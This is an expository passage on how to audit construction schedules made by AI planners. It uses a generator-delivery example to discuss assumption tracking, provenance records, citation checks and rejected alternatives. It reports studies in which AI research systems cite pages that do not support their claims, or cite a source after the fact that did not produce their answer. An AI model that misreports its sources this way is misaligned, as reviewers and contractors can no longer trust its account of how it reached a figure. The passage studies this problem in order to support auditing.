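A list of assumptions does not show which dates to distrust when one of them fails. AI researchers worked on a general form of this problem decades ago and built truth maintenance systems, programs that record how another program reached its conclusions. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attaches a label to each conclusion. The label lists the sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows, and it has to meet four conditions:

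- The conclusion follows from every set in the label.
- No set in the label contradicts itself.
- Any other consistent set that yields the conclusion contains one of the listed sets.
- No listed set contains another, so the label has no superfluous assumptions.

Let H stand for the assumption that the customer hands over the site on day 0. Let P, S, G, E and C stand for the planned durations of site preparation, structure, generator procurement, electrical installation and commissioning. The links between tasks can be premises, which hold without any assumptions in de Kleer's system.

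| Conclusion | Assumptions it rests on | If the generator takes 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation ends on day 20 | H, P | unchanged |
| Structure ends on day 80 | H, P, S | unchanged |
| Generator arrives on day 70 | G | day 110 |
| Electrical installation starts on day 80 | H, P, S, G | day 110 |
| Electrical installation ends on day 120 | H, P, S, G, E | day 150 |
| Commissioning ends on day 140 | H, P, S, G, E, C | day 170 |
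| Site preparation and structure have no float | H, P, S, G | 30 days of float |

When G fails, every conclusion with G in its label loses its support. The planned dates for site preparation and the structure are still supported, but the float on those tasks is not. The contractor's extension of time depends on that float. The late handover affected tasks whose dates do not depend on the generator, but whether the handover delayed completion depends on G.

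A conclusion can still be true after it loses its support. If the generator had taken 75 days, G would have failed, but the project could still have finished on day 140. The planner can avoid this false alarm by using a weaker assumption, delivery by day 80, in the labels for electrical installation and commissioning. Those dates then lose their support only if delivery is late enough to move them.

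De Kleer's system can also keep incompatible assumptions. It records that 70 and 110 days can't both be true but preserves the conclusions that follow from each, so a reviewer could see both day 140 and day 170, with the reasons for each. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two candidate durations for each of the five tasks make 32 possible schedules, and *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) describes how labels can grow exponentially. A practical planner could store a single set of assumptions for each date and keep alternatives only for the few durations that matter most.

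Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that the planner should record these dependencies when it draws the conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated long series of chats in which an agent verified items such as software packages and later had to decide whether to publish them. In between, something an item depended on failed, for example because somebody revoked a security key. An agent that remembered only separate facts published 62% of the affected items. An agent that also recorded what each verification depended on published 0.3%, but this rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the chats mentioned the dependencies in different sessions from the verifications.

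*PACMI* (2026) also applies truth maintenance to agent memory, but it takes the dependencies from annotations and leaves inferring them from raw text to future work. Neither system handles schedules. Scheduling software already stores the links between tasks, but it does not store the link between a duration and the assumption behind it, which is at least as easy to lose as the links in these experiments.

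### An assumption entry for the generator

An AI planner can store each assumption as an entry with eight fields. A planner that had read the whole tender file might have written the entry below.

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A sentence that events could prove wrong | The generator will be on site by day 80. |
| Value and range | The planned value, its plausible limits and the point at which the finish moves | 70 days; range 70 to 110; the finish moves above 80 |
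| Source | Where the value came from, and any conflicting evidence | Historical average; conflicts with a supplier's quotation of 110 days |
| Confidence | How likely the statement is to hold, and why | Low, because the quotation exceeds 80 days |
| Dependent tasks | Tasks whose dates or float would change | Electrical installation and commissioning (dates); site preparation and structure (float) |
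| Owner | The person who must check the assumption and act on it | The contractor's procurement manager |
| Warning sign | An observable event that shows the assumption is failing | A supplier quotes more than 80 days, or nobody has confirmed 80 or fewer by the time of the order |
| Date | When the planner made the entry, and when the owner must check it | Made with the tender draft; check before signing the contract |

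The statement uses day 80 rather than the 70 days so that a delivery on day 76 would not count as a failure. A full source field would also let a reviewer trace the average back to its data.

The tender file already contained the warning sign, a quotation above 80 days, when the planner made the entry. Anyone reading the entry before approval would have had good reason to call the supplier. If they approved the baseline anyway, a later reviewer would know that they had seen the conflict and could fairly hold them responsible.

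A percentage in the confidence field is of little use until somebody has compared many of the AI planner's earlier percentages with what happened. Until then, a word such as "likely" and a reason for it are probably more informative. The assumption's owner should be a person with the authority to change the order or tell the customer, even if an AI system monitors the warning sign.

The format does not supply knowledge that the planner lacks. If the planner had missed the quotation, it might have entered a range of 60 to 80 days and marked its confidence as high. A reviewer could still find the omission by comparing the entry's source field with the tender file, but the person who approved the baseline would have caught it only by making the same comparison.

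### Assumptions the AI planner never states

Some assumptions are never recorded because the planner makes them implicitly. An AI planner trained on thousands of schedules may start generator procurement on day 0 because most of those schedules did. That start date assumes that the engineers have finished the specification and that the contractor can pay the deposit that day. The training data may also come from years when generators were easier to get. None of this appears in the tender file, and the planner may not indicate that it made a choice.

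Implicit assumptions can be the ones that matter most. When Dewar and colleagues examined a draft of future Army doctrine, they identified 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Of the nine they list as a sample, only the implicit ones were arguably important by their definition. One was that the Army's long-range weapons would be militarily effective. Dewar later wrote that a typical application of the method turns up one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. These are the developers' own accounts, and the 1993 report concedes that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works.

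A language model can search for such assumptions. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that share household tasks without seeing everything in the house. The models' written reasoning often relied on guesses about hidden objects or a partner's plans without comparing those guesses. The paper's system collects the guesses into a decision tree and ranks them by how much they would reduce uncertainty and affect the next action. Agents using this system completed more of their tasks than agents that relied on frequent messages to each other. When the system runs out of guesses in the written reasoning, it can propose new ones, but only about things already mentioned in its context, so it would probably miss a specification that nobody has mentioned.

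In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with requirements that the user left unsaid but the model could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Newer models may do better than this February 2026 result, but a contractor should not treat an AI planner's own list of assumptions as complete. Nobody seems to have measured how many assumptions AI-made schedules leave out.

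Sensitivity runs can expose some assumptions. Ordinarily, an analyst changes one duration and recalculates the finish. With an AI planner, the analyst can also change the documents and rerun the planner. For the generator, the analyst might remove the quotation from the tender file, or change it from 110 days to 60. If the planner keeps returning about 70 days, the figure probably doesn't depend on the quotation, and the analyst should check whether it came from a default, a database or something the model learned in training. Each version needs several runs, because Sharma and Sharma found that a change in wording alone can alter a model's schedule.

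But an analyst can vary only the figures that a plan includes. In *Neal*, the schedule for the hillside houses left out the crews, so an analyst had no crew figure to change. The unfinished specification also has no figure to change, unless somebody thinks to add it as a task.

Independent reviewers are better at noticing what is missing. Dewar recommends showing them the list and saying it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages a newcomer to add something obvious. A procurement specialist would probably ask within minutes whether the specification was ready. Reviewers can also compare the schedule with the cost estimate, since GAO advises planners to use the same data and assumptions for both. If the contractor took the generator's price from the supplier's quotation but its delivery time from an average, a reviewer comparing the schedule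 with the estimate would find the 110 days.

Reviewers tend to miss what everyone in their trade takes for granted. RAND's web page for Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. A second AI model has probably learned from much of the same text as the first, so it might miss the same assumptions and be a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

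### Ranking assumptions by their effect

Listing assumptions more thoroughly also makes each one harder to find. Dewar and colleagues set no upper limit on a list's length but consider 2,000 assumptions "clearly too many". A tool like nPlan's can generate 8,000 activities with a reason for each duration. A contractor could include the generator in such a list and later claim to have disclosed it, although no approver could have been expected to find it.

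The planner should therefore rank the assumptions by their effect on the outcome. A simple rule is to set each assumption to the worst value in its range, leave the others as planned, and recalculate:

effect = recalculated finish date − planned finish date

The generator's effect is 170 − 140 = 30 days. A handover 10 days late has an effect of 10 days. The structure would have to take 90 days instead of 60 to match the generator's effect. Because float can determine who pays for a delay, the planner should also calculate how much each assumption changes the float on tasks that depend on the other party, and rank the assumption by the larger of the two effects.

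The range has to come from evidence about the particular task. If an analyst instead adds 20 days to every duration, the generator delays the finish by only 10 days because it has float, while each of the other four tasks delays it by 20, so the generator ranks last.

An optimistic range would also hide the generator's effect on the finish date. With a range of 65 to 75 days, the generator would appear to have no effect. To prevent this, the range should include every figure for the same quantity in the project documents, unless the planner records why a figure does not apply. The generator's range would then extend to 110 days, provided the planner had found the quotation. Someone other than the planner should also check the ranges of tasks with little float, since a small error in one of them can move the finish date.

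Changing one assumption at a time can miss delays that affect the finish only in combination. Suppose the planner had split the generator's procurement into manufacture and shipping, which would share the 10 days of float. If either took 8 days longer than planned, the finish would not change, but if both did, the finish would move by 6 days. GAO recommends a schedule risk analysis, in which software simulates the project many times with varying durations. This can catch such cases if the ranges of durations are sound.

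Even with a good ranking, someone must decide how many assumptions to show the approvers. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to include too many rather than too few, and to shorten the list only together with the organisation's leaders or on their authority. The planner can keep the full list in the plan record and give approvers the top of it. The record should then state where the list was cut and who chose the cutoff, in case a later dispute concerns an assumption just below it.

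## Data sources and the path from source to plan

The assumption entry for the generator lists "historical average" as the source of the 70 days. To check that, a reviewer needs to know whose history it was, which deliveries went into the average and what the AI planner did with the result. This information is the figure's provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing.

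A citation records much less than that. It links a statement to a source where the reader can look for support, but it doesn't show how anyone got from the source to the statement, and a writer can add it afterwards. A log lists events in order, such as the planner opening a file and then calling a model. It may contain everything the reviewer needs without connecting any event to the 70 days. An explanation gives a reason, for instance that past deliveries are a better guide than a first quotation, but even a persuasive reason may not be why the planner chose 70. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between narratives that rationalize an outcome and explanations that offer testable evidence.

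### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's PROV model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset, a quotation or an estimate. An activity, such as a database query or a model call, takes place over time and acts on entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity.

Three relations matter most. An activity "used" an entity if it drew on that entity. An entity "was generated by" the activity that produced it, and it "was derived from" another entity if that other entity affected it in some way.

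W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates this with a newspaper chart of crime statistics. A blogger thinks the chart contains an error and looks up its provenance, which shows that an employee of a chart company combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart from the result. The blogger now knows which data and which two steps to check, and whom to ask.

Derivation is harder to establish than use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Painting used the paint, but the picture would not normally count as derived from it. The standard requires some influence for derivation but doesn't specify how to establish it. Software can easily record that a program opened a file, but not whether the contents affected the result. A reviewer can determine that for an ordinary calculation by reading the formula, but not for a language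 model, which has no formula to read.

PROV also treats every version of a document as a separate entity. It counts plans as entities too, because they change and need their own provenance. The tender draft and the approved baseline would therefore each have an entry, with a link showing that one is a revision of the other.

### Prompts and model calls

The 2013 standard has no specific terms for a prompt or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, whose name, provider and settings are recorded, and generates a response. The agent's decision is an entity that later steps can use. These records are in the same graph as the ordinary data and tasks, so a reviewer can trace a result back through the model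 call to the original data.

The team built this into Flowcept, an open-source tool. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code and wraps the model in another piece of software. Flowcept then captures the inputs and outputs as the system runs.

The intended use was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and GPT-4o picks a setting from the scored options. Because every decision feeds into the next, one error can spread through the whole part. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that mimics the printing process. They showed how to query the graph for:

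- the full history of a decision, back to the first input
- the decision for a given layer, the options with their scores, and the model's reasoning
- the prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the effect of a decision on later steps
- the origin of faulty data and the results it reached

The same queries, run on a schedule, would find the options the planner had for the generator and every date that depends on the choice of generator. However, the query for a decision's history follows "used" links, so it returns everything a step took in, including any unused paint. The reasoning it retrieves is the text of the model's response, which may not be the real reason. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it demonstrates the queries without measuring how complete the graph is or how much overhead the recording adds. Their first version also stores only the agent's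 name and identifier, so the user of an AI planner would have to add the planner's software version.

### The provenance of the 70 days

Suppose the AI planner had kept a graph of this kind, and the average came from version 4 of the contractor's own purchase history.

| Activity | What it used | What it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Purchase history, version 4 | Twelve delivery times and their average, 70 days |
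| Document search | Tender file | Extracts, including the supplier's quotation of 110 days |
| Model call | A prompt with the average and a description of the task | An estimate of 70 days |
| Schedule building | The estimate and the links between tasks | Generator procurement, day 0 to 70 |

The planning software, acting on behalf of the contractor, is the agent for all four activities. It derived the average from the purchase history, the estimate from the average, and the task from the estimate. The search retrieved the quotation, but no later step used it.

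If the prompt had contained the quotation, the graph would show that the model call used it, in W3C's sense, although the estimate might still not derive from it. A reviewer would investigate the two cases differently. If the quotation never reached the model, the fault lies in how the software passes material between steps. If it did, there may have been a reason the model used the average instead. In both cases, the contractor's software had retrieved the 110-day figure before the contractor signed.

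The query deserves a look as well. Suppose that eight of the twelve generators were small standard units, which took 50 days on average, and four were large custom-built ones, which took 110:

(8 × 50 + 4 × 110) ÷ 12 = 840 ÷ 12 = 70 days

If the new generator is large, the contractor's own historical data matches the quotation. A reviewer could discover this in minutes from the query and the twelve rows, but not from the words "historical average" alone.

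### Available, retrieved, cited, influential

A basis document might list "tender file and purchase history" as its sources. Most readers would infer that the planner had considered the quotation. The list conflates four facts, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Fact | Evidence for it | Purchase history | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source was available | A list of the files and databases the planner could open | Yes | Yes |
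| The planner retrieved it | The text that each search or query returned | Yes | Yes |
| The plan cites it | The references in the plan | Yes | No |
| It changed the result | A comparison with a run that lacks the source | Probably, but untested | No, since it never reached the model |

Knowing one of these facts doesn't settle the others, because a model can cite a page it never retrieved, and an uncited document can change a figure. In a forensic review, availability helps reviewers decide what the contractor should have known, and influence helps them decide what produced the 70 days.

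### How often AI citations hold up

Citations are usually the easiest of the four to find, so it matters how far a reviewer can rely on them. Most of the evidence on their reliability concerns AI systems that research a question on the web and write a report.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models do this and used another model to compare each cited claim with the page behind it. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The judging model also failed claims that the page didn't mention or left uncertain, so the unsupported claims weren't necessarily false. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered support from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude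 Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced both and may do better.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 79.1% for GPT-5's research mode and 72.3% for YouChat's, with lower figures for other products.

Some faults arise when one part of a system passes material to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source research systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write. Citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed them. In the best of the three systems, extracts from single documents had a fault in 3.8% of cases, but summaries that combined all the documents from a search had one in 62.0% of the sampled sentences. When the agent that writes the final report received the original extracts instead of another agent's notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of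 tasks. An AI planner that condenses a tender file in several stages could lose track of the quotation in the same way.

None of these studies covers schedules. A tender file is smaller and more stable than the web, so a planner should find it easier to cite correctly, but that needs testing.

A citation can also be correct without naming the source the model relied on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, finds a document that confirms this and cites it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this. They had a model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker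 and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

The copied words moved 9% to 15% of the citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly did no better. Khan and Bhuyan point out, more charitably, that the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. They also used a small model. Still, their result matters for auditing plans, because a reviewer who finds "70 days" in the cited document has not established that the figure came from there.

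### Measuring a source's influence

The most direct test of a source's influence is to remove it and rerun the planner, as in the sensitivity runs for hidden assumptions. According to *Jevidence* (2026), this leave-one-out test takes *m* + 1 runs for *m* pieces of a document, one with everything and one for each removal. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer version, which keeps the generated text fixed, removes one retrieved paper and measures how much the model's word probabilities change, separately for each part of a research idea. A contractor could score each duration in a schedule the same way if its model provider gives access to those probabilities.

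Leave-one-out fails when two sources contain the same information. Suppose a procurement memo repeats the 70 days from the purchase history, and the model would estimate 90 days without either. If only one of them is removed, the estimate stays at 70 days because the other is still there. Both sources therefore score zero, although together they lowered the estimate by 20 days.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this. As *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) explains, they average a source's contribution over different subsets of the other sources. Here, whichever source is added first lowers the estimate by 20 days and the other adds nothing, so each source's average is 10 days. But for 20 sources, leave-one-out takes only 21 runs, while an exact Shapley calculation has to consider 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Faster methods estimate the scores,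 for example by removing random groups of passages and fitting a simple model to the results.

Language models also complicate the measurement because their output can vary between identical runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that this variation can break some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values. The order of the sources can also affect the result, so *MaxShapley* (2025) shuffles them before each call.

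A low influence score is ambiguous even when the measurement is sound. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on some passages, then gave them those passages along with unfamiliar ones. Scores from all four methods they tested depended on what the model had already learned, and none could be used to reliably determine whether an answer came from the supplied text or from training. If the planner still returns 70 days after the purchase history is removed, it may have ignored the history when it had it, or it may have learned a typical delivery time in training that happens to match.

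A contractor could reasonably limit such tests to the few assumptions with the largest effect on the finish date or the float, and should run them while making the plan, because the model may be gone years later. During the *MaxShapley* project, Anthropic retired one of the models before the researchers had finished expanding their dataset.

### What to keep for each source

The planner should store six things for every source it retrieves, including those it doesn't go on to use.

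| Item | What it lets a reviewer do | Entry for the purchase history |
|---|---|---|
| Content snapshot | Read what the planner read | The twelve rows that the query returned |
| Version | Tell this edition from earlier and later ones | Version 4 |
| Retrieval time | Establish what the planner could have known | The date and time of the query |
| Transformations | Repeat each step between the source and the figure | The query, its filters and the averaging |
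| Licence | Know who may copy the data or see them | Internal use; supplier names confidential |
| Known defects | Judge whether the source suited the task | Mixes small and large generators |

The quotation's version would include any later revision by the supplier, and its snapshot would show how long the offer was valid. A quotation that expired before the tender would be weaker evidence against the 70 days.

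Many systems keep only a link to a source, but the page may have disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, so those pages had probably never existed. The other dead links led to pages that had once been real. When models could use a link checker while writing, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead. However, a link that works when the plan is written may be dead by the time a claim is made years later, when a snapshot would still be readable.

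A working link can also mislead, because the content behind it may have changed. Suppose the record contains only a link to the contractor's live purchase database. By the time of the dispute, the contractor has added this generator's delivery time of 110 days. The same query now returns thirteen deliveries, and their average is 950 ÷ 13, or about 73 days. The reviewer would find a figure that doesn't match the plan and might wrongly conclude that the planner had misreported its source.

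Hirsch and colleagues checked citations against the documents their systems had logged instead of downloading the pages again, which avoided such problems as well as paywalls and differences between download tools. A link to a tender file of several hundred pages also doesn't identify the relevant passage.

### The case for explicit provenance

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build this kind of record into AI agents from the start. It gives three reasons. Components can cause harm in combination even if each has passed its own audit. Assigning responsibility requires evidence of what each party contributed and could have foreseen. Existing logs are too coarse to supply that evidence and arrive too late to prevent the harm. The paper concludes that explicit provenance is "the only viable basis" for making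 responsibility computable.

They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's decisions are removed or neutralized)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies bear the remaining responsibility. The test of foresight is objective and takes into account information the party should have had. The contractor therefore could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had read the quotation, because the quotation was in its own file.

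The probabilities are harder to obtain. Suppose the harm is that the contractor promised day 140 with a generator that needed 110 days. This happened, so the first probability is 1. If an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the bid team would have signed anyway had the software passed on the quotation, the software vendor's contribution is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. But the 40% is a guess about people, and no provenance graph contains it. Hu and colleagues accept that the measure is a theoretical anchor and suggest approximating it by replaying runs with parts removed. A replay can show what the software would have produced, but not what the bid team would have done with it.

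Hu and colleagues studied a different problem, whether an AI agent's early steps can predict that its run will fail. They trained monitors on records of agents working on four benchmarks, and the monitors predicted failure much better than chance. On web tasks, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the run. They attribute that sign to the developer who supplied the search skill. But a step that predicts failure may not have caused it, so the experiment supports early warning more than it supports dividing up responsibility.

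"The only viable basis" is also too strong for plans. In *Leavell*, the board settled a disputed duration without any such record by choosing a figure between the parties' two positions, although provenance would have given the board better grounds for its decision.

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that record-keeping adds costs and favours large firms by arguing that lack of trust holds back AI agents more than missing infrastructure does. They cite research showing that self-driving cars were deployed faster in cities that put safety and transparency first. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but record-keeping would still cost a small contractor just as much.

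Storage is probably the smallest part of that burden. If a planner made a separate model call for each of 8,000 activities, with 200 kilobytes of text per prompt, the prompts would take up 1.6 gigabytes. Most would repeat the same documents, which the planner can store once and refer to.

Privacy is harder to handle because purchase histories and site records contain the names of employees and suppliers' staff, and the contractor may have to delete personal data while a dispute could still arise. Removing names before they enter a prompt is easier than removing them from thousands of stored prompts later.

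Confidentiality may be the hardest problem to manage because the people who most want to see the record are the contractor's opponents. The quotation contains the supplier's price, and other parts of the tender file may reveal the contractor's profit margin. One solution is to store the graph separately from the contents of the documents. The customer could then see that the software retrieved a delivery quotation and that no later step used it, and an independent expert could read the quotation. This works less well if the 70 days came from a vendor's database of other companies' projects, which the vendor may have no right to disclose. The contractor would then have to defend a figure whose source it can't inspect, unless it negotiated access for a reviewer before using the tool.

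## Rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them

Suppose the tender file also contained an offer from a second supplier, who could deliver the generator in 80 days for $400,000 more than the first. Each day of late completion costs $20,000. The approved schedule does not show this offer, because a schedule contains only the options its planner chose. A reviewer has to look in the plan record for rejected alternatives, which are options the planner considered but did not choose.

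Either side might want to find the offer there. The customer could use it to argue that the contractor knew of a faster generator and took a risk on a cheaper one. If a tribunal rejects the 70 days, the contractor could use the offer as evidence that it could realistically have had a generator in 80 days, which it must show to regain its 10-day extension.

### Four reasons an option is missing from a plan

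| What happened | Example | What a reviewer should examine |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never generated the option | Hiring a temporary generator | Whether a competent planner would have thought of it |
| The planner found it infeasible | A generator too heavy for the access road | Whether the limit was real, and who set it |
| The planner found it worse | The second supplier's offer | The comparison and the assumptions behind it |
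| The planner ran out of time to examine it | A third supplier who had not replied by the tender deadline | Who decided to stop, and whether waiting was possible |

*MSc-IT Study Material*, a set of university course notes, makes the same point about design in general. If someone later finds a solution that seems better, a record of the options shows whether the designers rejected it or never considered it.

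The distinction between infeasible and worse alternatives comes from research on explaining plans. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), an explanation can show that the alternative plan fails to reach some goal, or that it is in some sense less optimal. In practice, an alternative can move from one category to the other. If the contractor's management had capped extra spending at $300,000, the second supplier's offer would count as infeasible, and the reviewer should ask about the cap instead of the comparison. Calling an alternative infeasible also tends to end discussion of it, so a contractor has some incentive to use the word loosely.

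A list of rejected alternatives can't include an option the planner never generated. A reviewer can infer from a missing entry that an option never came up only if the software logs every option automatically as it arises. If the planner writes the list from memory at the end, it could have forgotten the option or left it out. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) proposes that AI agents that do research keep the hypotheses they have explored separate from promising directions they have not. A planner could keep a similar list of unexplored options, which would at least include the gaps it noticed.

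### Issues, options and criteria

Designers have tried to record their choices systematically since the early 1970s. They call the result design rationale, the reasoning that explains and justifies design decisions. One early method, the issue-based information system (IBIS), structures notes and doesn't need a computer. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) describes designers using it to write down each question they deliberate (an issue), the proposed answers (positions) and the points for and against each answer (arguments). The resolution is the decision about which answers to accept. For the generator, the issue is which supplier to use, and the positions are the two suppliers. The extra $400,000 is an argument against the second supplier, and the resolution is to use the first.

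An IBIS record would leave out the most important part of this decision, because IBIS cannot show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it omits questions that nobody debated. Whether the second supplier is worth paying for depends on how long the first will take, and the AI planner set the first supplier's time by entering an average, without any debate. A later variant, the procedural hierarchy of issues (PHI), includes every design question as an issue, debated or not, and links two issues if the answer to one influences the answer to the other. A PHI record would therefore connect the 70 days to the choice of supplier.

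Another notation, questions, options and criteria (QOC), adds the standards designers use to compare the options. Here the criteria might be finish date and price. With 70 days in the plan, the two suppliers tie on finish date and the first is cheaper. A reviewer could see at once that nobody had compared them on the risk of late delivery. However, designers build a QOC chart alongside the design to explain it, and the chart does not record how they reached their decision. Somebody may have added an option afterwards to make the comparison look complete.

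### Decision records in software

Software teams use a lighter format called the architecture decision record. *Context Matters* (2026) describes it as a version-controlled way to record the reasons for a system's architecture, and credits Nygard with popularizing it. Teams usually write each record as a plain text file and store it with the code.

Newer tools adapt the idea to AI coding agents. *Lore* (2026) puts the records in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each change. Before an agent modifies a file, it loads that file's decision history, and lines marked "Rejected:" keep it from exploring the same alternatives again.

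This saves work but could also preserve a mistake. An agent that read only that the contractor had rejected the second supplier might never reconsider the offer, even after somebody noticed the 110 days. Lore has a command that lists constraints that may be outdated. Rejections need the same check, which is possible only if each rejection includes a record of what it depends on.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the agent asks the programmer for decisions as they work, and the answers are kept in an editable record and linked to the code. A scheduling tool could link the choice of supplier to the generator activity in the same way, but the contractor would have to freeze a copy of the record at approval.

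### How well people keep and use them

Design rationale has a discouraging record in practice. Several organisations, including the United Nations and the West German parliament, tried IBIS between 1970 and 1980, but according to Fischer and colleagues none of the systems got past the pilot stage. PHI did somewhat better. An American physician used it for 11 weeks to write the equivalent of 500 pages on health care policy, but in that case the record was itself the product. Architecture students who had to document their reasoning while designing a shopping centre managed to do so until they began to draw the buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue. Many people avoided the method because the immediate benefits did not justify the effort.

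Surveys suggest that software developers record rejected options less often than most other information about their decisions. Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, questioned 81 experienced designers. Sixty-five said they often or always considered alternative designs, but only 35 said they documented discarded decisions that frequently. The most common reason for not documenting rationale was lack of time or budget. The designers also recorded the benefits of a design about twice as often as its weaknesses (69% against 36%), and Tang and colleagues suspect a tendency to present good news. Al Safwan and Servant, in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), interviewed 20 developers and surveyed 24 more about the reasons behind code changes. Alternatives were among the items developers recorded least often and found hardest to recover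 later. Three interviewees didn't think alternatives belonged in the rationale, and one objected that "alternatives is not something that you actually implement!"

These are self-reports, but counts of files support them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) explains that Buchgeher and colleagues searched file names and contents, checked the results by hand, and found 921 public software repositories with at least one decision record. About half contained fewer than five records. *Context Matters* takes this as a sign that many teams give up after a trial, although some projects may have made few decisions worth recording.

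There is less evidence on whether the records help anyone. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) reports a study by Karsenty in which designers reusing an earlier mechanical design had documents explaining the reasons for it. The documents answered 41% of their questions. *Design rationale* (2008) concluded that many, if not most, research projects in the field had received little or no empirical evaluation.

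With an AI planner, software can add an entry to these records whenever the planner retrieves an offer, using almost no staff time. But the entries may still go unread, and Karsenty's result suggests that even careful authors fail to anticipate more than half of what later readers will ask.

### Replanning with the rejected option

A reviewer can answer some unanticipated questions by having the planner try the option they ask about. Researchers in automated planning call the result a contrastive explanation because it answers "why A rather than B?"

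When giving a reason for a choice, it helps to name the alternative that was rejected. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. Similarly, a contractor who says it chose a supplier for its price has explained why it didn't choose a more expensive one, but the customer may want to know why it didn't choose a faster one.

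Krarup and colleagues first studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". Almost 90% of the questions were contrastive and concerned a specific decision. Participants most often asked why the plan included a step at all (75 questions) or why it used one action instead of another (35). In another 17, they asked why the plan had left something out, as the customer would about the second supplier.

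The method then has four steps:

1. The user asks a contrastive question, such as why the plan doesn't use the second supplier.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint: the plan must use the second supplier.
3. The system adds the constraint to the description of the planning problem.
4. The same planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans.

The user can then add further constraints and repeat the process until satisfied.

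The second supplier would deliver the generator on day 80, the day the structure is ready. Electrical installation would start that day and the project would finish on day 140, as in the original plan, but the project would cost $400,000 more. Rejecting the offer was therefore sound, provided the first supplier needed only 70 days.

The comparison changes if the reviewer also replaces the 70 days:

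| First supplier delivers in | Finish with first supplier | Finish with second supplier | Late costs avoided | Net gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days | day 140 | day 140 | $0 | −$400,000 |
| 100 days | day 160 | day 140 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 110 days | day 170 | day 140 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

At 110 days, the offer saves 30 days, worth 30 × $20,000 = $600,000, and leaves the contractor $200,000 better off. It breaks even at 100 days. If the first supplier had taken 95 days, the project would have finished 15 days late at a cost of $300,000, and the contractor would still have been right to refuse the $400,000 offer.

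The contrastive method alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner agree on the available actions, the goal and essentially the starting situation, and differ only in their constraints and preferences. If both accept the 70-day figure, the planner will reject the second supplier every time. The reviewer has to know that the figure is open to doubt and change it as well.

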